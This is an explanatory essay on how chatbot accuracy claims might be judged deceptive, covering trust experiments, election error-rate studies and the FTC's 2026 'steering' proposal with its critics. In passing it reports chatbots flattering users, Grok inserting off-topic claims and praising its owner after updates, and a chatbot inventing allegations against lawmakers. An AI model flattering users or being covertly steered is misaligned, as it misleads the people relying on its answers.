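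People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve the answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people's ratings moved closer to that confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

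This matters legally because companies can influence how long and how confident their chatbots' answers are. If a company knew its model's diagnosis was uncertain and still let the model write three confident paragraphs, it would have trouble arguing that it hadn't contributed to the user's confidence.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when an AI's answers express doubt. In the study, 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They relied less on wrong answers, but still relied on them to some extent. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The two phrasings are nearly the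 same, so small changes in wording seem to matter a good deal.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up with 308 people that varied what came with the answer. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding sources, or leaving visible inconsistencies in the explanation, made them rely less on wrong answers.

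In one experiment, sources helped people who were trying to answer a question correctly and had the links in front of them. Links are less useful as a sign that an answer is correct. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, tested chatbots on election questions in June 2026, the two most accurate models differed greatly in how many sources they cited.

### Do general warnings change what people do?

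A warning can reduce trust without improving judgment, since people may become warier of everything. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures. Each person answered alone, saw a model's advice and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, others saw advice with the uncertain parts highlighted, and others saw advice that left them to work out the final answer.

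With these measures, people followed bad advice less often, but in general they did not get better at choosing when to follow advice, because they also turned down good advice. A fixed disclaimer would likely have this effect, since it is the same beside every answer. The participants also did only one short session. Someone who sees the line under a chat box every day for a year has probably stopped reading it, so the experiment may overstate the line's effect in ordinary use.

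Models have mostly stopped putting warnings in their medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, tested models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not qualified to give medical advice. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for models from 2025. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

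Recommending a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so the newer models may still have done that often. Many of the old disclaimers were also boilerplate, so users lose little without them. But a disclaimer inside an answer can be specific to the question, and as these disappear, users are left with only the line under the chat box.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

In its 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC wrote that consumers have learned to trust AI systems for many uses. It cited a *Forbes* article headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI". In a comment urging the FTC to withdraw the proposal, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, traced the citation to its source.

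The headline figure comes from a study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic (2026) took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, and had another Claude model record whether each one showed any of 11 behaviours that the company associates with using AI well. According to Anthropic's chart of the results, the model found one of these behaviours, checking facts and claims that matter, in 8.7% of conversations. The headline figure is the percentage of conversations in which the model did not find it.

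Anthropic counted conversations, not users. If every user checked facts in one conversation out of eleven, 91% of conversations would still contain no check. Some conversations, such as a request to make an email friendlier, may also have had nothing to check.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic could see only what people typed, so a user who looked up a claim in another tab would count as not having checked it. The company acknowledged this, and the National Consumer Law Center emphasizes it. On the other hand, the people in the sample were probably more enthusiastic and experienced than most users, and the study left out one-question chats, whose users may check even less.

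The comparisons within the study are more useful than the 91%. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, people visibly checked facts in 5.5% of conversations, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Polished work may discourage checking, although people could also have been testing the app outside the conversation.

In September 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its courses. About half described checking Claude's work against something external, such as a document, a test or another person. Most were daily users who had volunteered to talk about this, so the figure can't be compared with the 91%. The obstacles they described are more informative. Of the 62 who named an obstacle to checking, the largest group cited a lack of expertise in the subject, not a lack of time. A warning to check important information is therefore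 hardest to follow for people who lack that expertise.

The National Consumer Law Center argues that Americans do not trust AI in the first place, citing a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% thought they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21% most or almost all of the time. But someone can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular answer. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025), a survey of more than 1,000 web users, reported that 82% were sceptical of AI content but only 8% always checked the sources. The other 92% may include people who check sometimes.

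People's reports of their own habits vary with the question. Among Martin's respondents, 18.6% said they always or usually clicked through to the sources of AI summaries in Google search. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, and 50% said they trusted the answers. Both click-through figures are self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate their own diligence.

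The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the FTC's footnote. Most conversations with a chatbot show no sign of fact-checking, and many people who say they are sceptical don't routinely look at the sources. This is still a problem for a company whose defence is that it told users to check.

### How often chatbots are wrong

There is no general error rate for chatbots. Researchers choose different questions and count different things as errors, and the results vary accordingly.

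*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the largest test of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. This includes missing or misleading sources, the most common problem, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. OpenAI and Microsoft had already said they were working to reduce hallucinations, Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and Perplexity advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes.

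Voting questions are a good test because they have definite answers and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models voting questions about ten US states in June 2026. Of the English answers, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. In more than half of those, the core answer was right but lacked something a voter would need, such as a deadline. The rest, 12% of the total, were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Nix (2026) reported in the *Time* article *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. This is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that nearly a third were false.

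Accuracy also depended on the product. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models did so between 61% and 66% of the time. The researchers asked each question only once. They also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the national error rate is probably lower.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran a larger test, which NPR reported. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, writes that its researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated,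 compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the app that voters use. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. Anthropic's objection also applies to the June test, in which the researchers used developer interfaces for five of the six models and listed this as a limitation.

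| Test | Answers tested | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News questions | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News questions | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules, ten states | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting rules | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
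| NewsGuard, August 2025 | News prompts about false claims | Chatbot repeated the claim | 35% |

The Forum AI figure comes from Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Counting answers with at least one error gives higher error rates than counting only those whose main answer is wrong, because a long answer has more chances to contain an error than a short one.

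The last row is easy to misread. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false stories already in circulation and writes some of its prompts to provoke a bad answer. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) noted that the rate had been 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so part of the rise comes from chatbots attempting questions they used to refuse.

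Chatbots do much worse on difficult tasks. *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for a guide to the ballot at an address in every US county (Schaul and Duncan 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of the more than 3,000 guides, 48% failed to give the address's congressional district. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

A chatbot with a substantial error rate may still leave people no worse informed than they would otherwise be. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues around the 2024 British election gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. Search results contain errors too, so a company could reasonably ask regulators to compare its chatbot with what people would have used instead. That comparison would help show whether chatbots do harm, but it is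 no defence for misstating the chatbot's accuracy.

### Matching the evidence to one advertisement

None of these figures proves that a particular advertisement is deceptive. Error rates on voting questions don't measure the accuracy of farm advice. The trust experiments mostly used invented products and people who knew they were in a study. They make it plausible that a confident answer or a long explanation will mislead users, but they don't measure how many users one company's chatbot has misled in this way.

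When a company makes a claim, it must already have evidence for it, so a court would want error rates for the version on sale while the advertisement was running. Companies now replace their models every few months, and the models in the June 2026 voting test are already out of date.

Error rates may also differ between audiences. In the June test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of answers to the same questions in Spanish. Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% in English. If a company translated an English advertisement word for word, it would be making Spanish speakers the same promise about a less reliable product.

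For the farm advertisement, Florida would need a copy test to establish what viewers think ChatGPT can do on a farm, and a test of how well that version of ChatGPT did those things. The copy test would be harder than the one for the symptom app, because many people in the control group would have used ChatGPT for years and seen its other advertisements, and some would call it dependable whichever film they watched. That would favor the advertiser, as it did in the TurboTax case, where a third of the people who saw only the TurboTax name already thought they could file for free. Subtracting the control result removes beliefs that the company's earlier advertising created as well as beliefs from other sources, so the better known a chatbot is, the smaller the net effect of any one advertisement is likely to be.

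## The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed an approach to AI products much broader than a copy test, which connects a false belief to one advertisement. It argued that years of marketing across the industry have led people to expect AI systems to aim for the best answer, and that a company probably deceives its users if it secretly aims its system at something else, which the FTC calls *steering*.

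The proposal covers both what AI companies owe their users and whether states such as Colorado may regulate AI. Many commenters agreed with the FTC on only one of these issues.

### Origin and status

The idea came from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order called for a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. It also directed the FTC's chairman to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

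The FTC released its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. Both commissioners were Republicans, and advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) suggest that commissioners whom the President can remove at will are likely to follow the President's priorities more closely. The draft appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41638), and the public had until 31 July to comment. It was still listed there as a proposal on 31 August 2026.

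Adopting the policy statement would not create new legal duties, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of Section 5 in each case. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. But an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, so a policy statement can change what companies do without the FTC suing anyone.

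### From marketing to a promise

The FTC's reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies have represented, outright and by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can.
2. Consumers believe this and rely on the answers.
3. A company that steers its system toward some other aim, without telling users, breaks the promise and probably deceives them.
4. A state law that compels such steering conflicts with Section 5, so federal law displaces it.

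The FTC takes its evidence of the promise from the companies' own marketing. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and comparable language from OpenAI about ChatGPT. It also quotes other taglines from the three companies, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket".

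The FTC also infers a promise from the type of product. People use AI systems to solve problems, so a company that sells one implies that the system is trying to solve the user's problem. This resembles the agency's older view that anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose.

As evidence of reliance, the FTC cites the disputed figure that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. It also cites Anthropic's research on people who ask Claude for guidance about relationships, personal development and spirituality.

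The FTC would consider a company to be steering its AI system if it intended the system to give "a worse output in service of another objective". Its examples include a company that trains its model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts, and one that makes its model avoid politically sensitive subjects without telling users. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FTC would treat steering the same whether the reason was profit, public pressure, employees' politics or compliance with a state law.

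In a passage quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the agency accepts that users might reasonably expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, and that someone who wants entertainment can ask for an inaccurate answer. It also concedes in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw".

### What a company would have to disclose

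Under the proposal, a company may steer its system if it clearly tells users it is doing so. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that is later moved into fine print probably would not be either. As in Removatron, the disclosure has to change what users would otherwise believe. The further the company departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

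Suppose the symptom app's company finds that people delete the app after it mentions cancer, and trains it to leave cancer out unless the user asks. Some users would then get worse answers so that the company could keep customers. Under the FTC's standard, the company would have to keep a notice such as "This app does not mention cancer unless you ask" near the answers. Hardly any company would display that notice, so the disclosure rule would work mainly by making the company give up the practice.

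### Mistakes, and claims about how rare they are

Under the FTC's proposal, ordinary hallucinations, meaning wrong answers that result from the limits of the technology, do not violate Section 5 by themselves. The agency also does not object when companies prevent cyberattacks or block content that the First Amendment does not protect.

The symptom app's poor results on rare illnesses would therefore fall outside the steering theory, as long as the company was trying to make the app as good as it could. But the FTC adds that a company may still deceive people by understating how often its system makes mistakes. This part of the proposal deals most directly with claims about reliability, but it changes little because the FTC had already applied the same rule to Workado's claim of 98.3% accuracy.

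The exemption is also less clear than it looks, because the FTC treats hallucination and design as opposites, while some hallucinations result partly from design choices. Kalai and colleagues found that models guess partly because companies tune them for benchmarks that reward guessing. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the technology law firm ZwillGen, treats the point at which a model stops guessing and admits uncertainty as a choice that developers have to make. A company that kept its model guessing to score well on public leaderboards would arguably be accepting worse answers in service of another objective. Not every such choice works against users, though, since some would rather have a guess than no answer.

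### What the proposal adds to net impression

In the Workado and Evolv cases, the FTC compared what a company claimed its product could do with what the product did. Under the proposal, it would compare what a company implied about its aims with how it designed the system. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Privacy (2026), describes this as a departure from the agency's earlier AI work, which mostly concerned claims about capability.

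Under the proposal, a chatbot that was right 99% of the time could break the law if its maker had deliberately skewed the other 1%, while a much less accurate chatbot would be legal if its maker was doing its best. To prove a case, the FTC would look for training instructions and internal messages as well as error rates. That could be easier than measuring accuracy, because a written instruction to avoid a subject shows what the company intended, regardless of how often the model follows it.

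The FTC would also use the whole industry's marketing to judge what impression an AI product gives. In the Kraft and TurboTax cases, the commissioners studied particular advertisements from each company. The basic idea of the new approach is sensible, because people have expectations of a product that don't come from its maker. The agency already applies the same reasoning to search engines, where it treats an unlabelled paid result as misleading whatever the search company has promised.

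Payment is easy to identify, though, and users can immediately understand the label "ad." An ideological aim is much harder to define or label. The search-engine precedent therefore gives the FTC better support against a chatbot that secretly favors a sponsor's products than against one whose developers hold particular views about history.

### Whether the companies made one promise

Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, wrote the most detailed partial defense of the proposal. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), written in a personal capacity, he agrees that AI products aren't exempt from Section 5, that companies need evidence for objective claims, that motive is irrelevant, and that fine print can't correct a prominent impression that contradicts it. He also wants the FTC to keep and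 expand the distinction between steering and hallucination. A company can deceive consumers if its design differs materially from what it represented and it hides the difference.

Sayyed objects that the FTC has assumed the promise without establishing that companies made it, and considers phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery. Under Kraft, less obvious implied claims need outside evidence, and the FTC offers no copy test or survey. It would also need to examine each company's claims separately. The fact-checking figure may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they think the developers trained the system to do. They could just as well expect the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

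Sayyed adds that the FTC's evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report characterising an employee's remarks. An agency that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims ought to have a comparable basis for its own enforcement policy.

The companies also make different promises. In their joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that xAI offered "unfiltered answers" while Anthropic offered a model trained to be safe. Customers can choose between the two, which is hard to reconcile with the FTC's view that they have no reason to expect AI products to aim for anything besides accuracy.

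The puffery argument works well for "thinking partner" and less well for "accurate" or "truth-seeking". If the maker of a "truth-seeking" chatbot had secretly instructed it to repeat something false, few judges would dismiss the phrase as puffery. The company itself would still have to have made the claim, and the FTC would need to show how people understood it.

Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reject the deception theory altogether in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). They compare AI systems to video games, which can promote political values without announcing them before purchase. Players learn about those values from reviews, and chatbot users can consult published tests of political bias. Purnell and Thierer also doubt that the FTC could prove deception when most language models already carry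 disclosures.

Those disclosures mostly concern mistakes, however, and warning users that a chatbot can be wrong doesn't tell them what its maker wants it to say. Some companies do publish their aims. ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) cites OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document with instructions such as answering factual questions from reliable sources. Few users open such a document, so it would probably not meet the FTC's standard, even though it describes the company's choices far more fully than any label could.

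### Whether there is an accurate answer to steer away from

ZwillGen objects that the FTC assumes models are naturally neutral until developers distort them. After only its first stage of training, a language model reproduces the patterns in its training text, including errors and disagreements. Developers make it more accurate through further training and instructions, which are also forms of steering.

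Some questions also have no best answer to compare a chatbot's response with. ZwillGen's lawyers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. ChatGPT named Franklin Roosevelt, Einstein and Martin Luther King, while Claude and Gemini named Henry Ford instead of Einstein. Neither list can be called a distortion, because no list is the correct one. Public Knowledge and its co-authors make a similar comparison with search engines, arguing that one can check a fact in an answer but that it makes little sense to ask whether the whole system is "accurate".

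Developers also change models for reasons that most users would welcome. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of OpenAI reworking ChatGPT-4o because it had become too flattering. Users who enjoyed the flattery got less of what they seemed to want but probably got better advice, so whether OpenAI steered the model away from their objectives depends on which objectives one counts.

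These objections seriously weaken the "worse output" test, because an enforcer can't measure a departure from a baseline that doesn't exist. They weaken the broken-promise argument much less, because its baseline is whatever the company told its customers. The three groups' own examples show this. They say that after one update Grok kept mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and that after another it heaped praise on xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Even without a theory of neutral models, it's clear that people who asked about something else weren't looking for this. If xAI had caused it deliberately, the conflict with "truth-seeking" would be plain. The groups cite the episodes to argue that the FTC applies its concerns selectively, since they know of no action against the company.

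Sayyed proposes a narrower version that would avoid the objection. The FTC would act only on facts it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data the company had promised not to use. It would not police the viewpoint or persuasiveness of advice, essays and judgments. Most of the FTC's examples would need rewriting to fit, because "equity" and "historical injustices" describe a viewpoint unless the company has also changed a checkable fact.

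The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, calls the proposal "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but argues that the FTC has overlooked foreign governments, which publish large amounts of free material that AI models learn from and cite. FDD's research found that state-aligned media were overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. FDD asks the FTC to clarify that hidden influence of this kind can be a material omission, that companies must tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversary government's sources, and that records of data sources count as evidence for accuracy claims.

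FDD's labels would name a source's origin without requiring anyone to judge whether the source was true, so they avoid much of the trouble with "accuracy". The records would fit existing substantiation law well. But a model usually picks up state media because it is plentiful and has no paywall, and the company may not have intended it. Requiring labels would therefore extend the proposal beyond deliberate steering. That limit also protects companies from liability for ordinary hallucinations. The labels would also be much easier to apply to web pages a chatbot has just retrieved than to its training material, which is hard to trace in a particular answer.

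### Who would judge the truth

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine the FTC issuing the same policy for newspapers. The agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth, that readers rely on them, and that a newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. Most people would call that censorship. The groups think a chatbot's developers make comparable choices about what to include and how to present it.

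The ACLU bases the same argument on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The Court held that the government may not correct private speech it considers biased. Sayyed is more cautious, noting that the Court did not decide how this applies to AI training and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the question separately.

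The three groups also doubt that any administration would judge accuracy neutrally. They cite a White House memorandum that falsely called the 2020 presidential election "rigged and stolen", and a federal health agency's rejection of the well-supported conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism. They add that a future FTC could use the same power over answers about climate science. Purnell and Thierer likewise expect later administrations to use the power against views those administrations dislike, and note that the Trump administration has criticised European governments for pressing American platforms over speech.

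Sayyed's concern is consistency. The FTC exempts certain kinds of refusals, while its examples of wrongful steering involve equity and left-wing ideology. But users whose requests the system refuses for undisclosed safety reasons also don't get what they asked for. To treat the two differently, the FTC needs evidence that users expect such refusals but not such steering.

The newspaper comparison is persuasive where the FTC would judge whether a chatbot's answers were slanted, but less so where a company has made a definite claim to sell its product. If a newspaper advertised "no sponsor influences our reviews" while taking money from sponsors, a regulator could use the payments to show a problem with the advertising, without deciding whether any review was fair. The ACLU and the three groups accept this kind of enforcement. So does the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which wants the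 FTC to withdraw the proposal and use Section 5 against companies that deceive people about their AI products.

The disclaimers raise a similar issue. Courts generally let the government require commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. Requiring a company to declare that it put ideology ahead of accuracy is different, because its developers may sincerely deny it. Public Knowledge and its co-authors suggest disclosing facts instead, such as a model's training sources, its benchmark results once the tests are good enough, or its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any conversation). In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. A system prompt already exists in writing, so publishing it wouldn't force the company to describe its motives. But it would reveal only part of how developers steer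 a model, because they also shape it through training.

### The dispute with Colorado

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. On 27 April a federal court stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. The legislature then replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, enacted on 14 May. The FTC acknowledges that the new version is "materially revised" but thinks it raises many of the same concerns.

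The FTC is concerned about liability for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An AI company might change accurate outputs to avoid that liability. If it kept advertising accuracy without disclosing the changes, it would be deceiving its customers, and in the FTC's view the state law would have pushed it to do so.

The new statute is narrower than that account suggests. From 1 January 2027, it covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and organisations that use the systems must notify the people affected. In discrimination cases brought under existing state law, the statute divides responsibility between developers and these organisations. A developer is responsible only for uses it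 intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Only the Colorado Attorney General can enforce the statute, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The statute excludes AI systems not intended for those decisions, but the marketing that the FTC quotes is for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, general chatbots that people use for advice and homework. Even if users of those chatbots were promised the best possible answer, an employer buying a tool to rank job applicants may not have been promised the same. The ACLU argues that employers and applicants would reasonably expect such a tool to comply with discrimination law. The FTC accepts that consumers don't expect output that is clearly outside the First Amendment's protection, and the ACLU regards discrimination in hiring as illegal conduct, not protected speech.

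### Whether correcting bias makes a system less accurate

The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejects the FTC's assumption that correcting bias reduces accuracy, and says that more than a decade of work on AI systems contradicts it. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition, which was trained mostly on white men's faces and worked badly on other people until developers improved the training data. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men more often because they hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations, in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

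Suppose the symptom app learned mostly from men's records and recognises 90% of heart attacks in men but only 60% in women. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women having heart attacks, it catches 1,500, or 75%. The company retrains it on more women's records, and it now catches 88% in men and 80% in women, for a total of 1,680, or 84%. Retraining made the app fairer and more accurate overall, though it now misses 20 more heart attacks among the men.

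A different kind of correction can lower accuracy, as the FTC fears. Suppose 90 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 80 of 100 in another. A lender who could predict this perfectly would approve 90 and 80. If the lender had to approve equal numbers from each group, it would get at least 10 decisions wrong. Disparate-impact law usually doesn't require equal numbers, since a company can defend a practice its business needs, but a cautious company might equalise them anyway. A correction can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the system and the method, and a developer can test which it does. The FTC could ask for that test before concluding that a company had suppressed anything.

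### Whether Section 5 can displace a state law

Federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, meaning that nobody can obey both or that the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The FTC maintains that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

The critics reply that Colorado requires no such thing. Sayyed points out that a company could obey both laws by adjusting its system to satisfy Colorado and disclosing the adjustment as the FTC recommends. The FTC's own disclosure standard therefore makes the conflict avoidable, at least where a clear disclosure is practical.

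The FTC also lacks an obvious source of authority to preempt state AI laws. The only preemption case it cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), involved a statute that gave a federal agency detailed control over interstate gas companies, whereas Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Public Knowledge and its co-authors note that when the FCC tried to enforce its own policy statement on internet access against Comcast, a federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to a responsibility Congress had given it. They also point out that Executive Order 14365 calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if a policy statement could override them.

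Purnell and Thierer are much closer to the FTC on state regulation than on speech. They think Colorado has overstepped, and they count more than 1,800 pending AI-related proposals, most of them in the states. A company can't build fifty versions of one model, so the strictest large state may set the rule for everyone. But they think Congress should write the national framework, and they accuse the FTC of confusing a state that imposes an ideology on AI companies with a company that chooses its own.

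Even critics of preemption accept the part of the FTC's position that says complying with state law does not excuse deceiving customers. Sayyed suggests replacing the whole preemption passage with that statement. A company that changed its hiring tool to comply with Colorado law but kept advertising the old accuracy figure would then still have to defend that figure.

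## Should this standard govern AI reliability claims?

Most critics of the FTC's proposal still want the agency to act against companies that make false claims about their AI products. They agree much less about presentations like the symptom app's, where every statement is true and the overall message may be false. The case for applying the net-impression standard to those presentations has six premises:

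1. The reliability of an AI product affects how people use it.
2. Users can't judge that reliability unaided.
3. They infer it from the whole presentation.
4. General warnings don't correct the inference.
5. A regulator or court can determine both what people infer and whether it is true.
6. The benefits exceed the cost in true claims that companies stop making and warnings that nobody needs.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and thought them independent, should be only about 53% sure that all six are true. The premises can also be true of one product and false of another, so the standard might suit the symptom app but be pointless for an app that writes limericks.

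### Reliability affects how people use a product

Someone who believes an app diagnoses illnesses as well as a doctor may not go to the doctor. But people also ask AI systems for party themes and pictures of dragons, where accuracy hardly matters. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, relied partly on this point in November 2026, when she vetoed a bill requiring generative AI systems to display a notice that their output "may be inaccurate". Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would have covered artistic work nobody expects to be factual.

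That is a good objection to a rule for every AI system, but it is weaker against the net-impression standard, because a claim must be material to be deceptive. The FTC wrote in 1983 that injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept", since both depend on whether consumers would have chosen differently. A company that advertises a story-writing app promises nothing about factual accuracy, so its customers have no false belief about it to act on.

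People use general chatbots both for tasks where accuracy matters and for tasks where it matters little, so an enforcer would have to look at which uses the company advertises. When OpenAI shows a family running a farm with ChatGPT, accuracy matters to the people watching, even if most of them will use it to write birthday poems.

### Users can't judge reliability unaided

People who use a chatbot every day learn a lot about it. The FTC partly allowed for this in 1983, when it said it would be cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap, frequently bought products and listed the public's familiarity with a product among the factors it would consider. Chatbots are cheap or free, and most users open them far more often than they buy such products. Because reliability varies so much by task, a user's own experience may be a better guide than any figure the company could publish. A programmer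 who has watched a model work on her code for a year knows more about how it handles that code than she could learn from a benchmark.

This is right about tasks where people quickly notice mistakes, such as code that fails to run or a recipe that tastes bad, but a wrong diagnosis can look like a right one for months.

Suppose again that the symptom app identifies 97% of common illnesses and 30% of rare ones. Someone who asks it about 20 common illnesses has a 54% chance of getting no wrong answers (0.97^20). A user who gets 20 right answers has correctly learned that the app is good at common illnesses. But those answers also make the user more likely to believe what the app says about a rare illness, where it has a 70% chance of being wrong.

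New models also make users' past experience an unreliable guide. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 after catching it inventing a court case may now be too suspicious of the current model. If a tool switched models last week, its users are relying on experience with the old one.

The premise therefore holds where people can't easily check the answers, but the FTC's caution is a good reason for enforcers not to intervene where checking is easy.

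### They infer it from the whole presentation

Users get their ideas about AI from news stories, colleagues and their own experience as well as from companies, so a copy test would probably find that a ChatGPT advertisement has only a small net effect. The symptom app is different because hardly anyone has heard of it, and most of what a new customer knows comes from its store page and film.

Defenders of the standard can reply that a chatbot's presentation includes its answers. The FTC evaluates "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", including the course of dealing after a sale. Experiments have also found that people put more trust in longer and more confident explanations, so the way ChatGPT writes may affect people's trust more than what OpenAI says on television.

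But applying the standard to the app's answers is legally difficult. The Supreme Court gives advertising less protection than other speech because advertising proposes a commercial transaction, and a paragraph about the causes of a rash doesn't propose one. A court could let the FTC regulate the film but not the tone of the app's answers. An enforcer could avoid most of this problem by challenging only the film and using the app's confident answers as evidence that nothing later corrected it.

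### General warnings don't correct the inference

New York's legislators evidently thought a general warning was worth having, since they passed the vetoed bill almost unanimously. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already shows such a warning on screen, while xAI puts Grok's in its terms of service.

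A general warning can correct the belief that a chatbot never makes mistakes, but the premise is about narrower beliefs, such as "this is as good as a doctor", which the warning does not correct.

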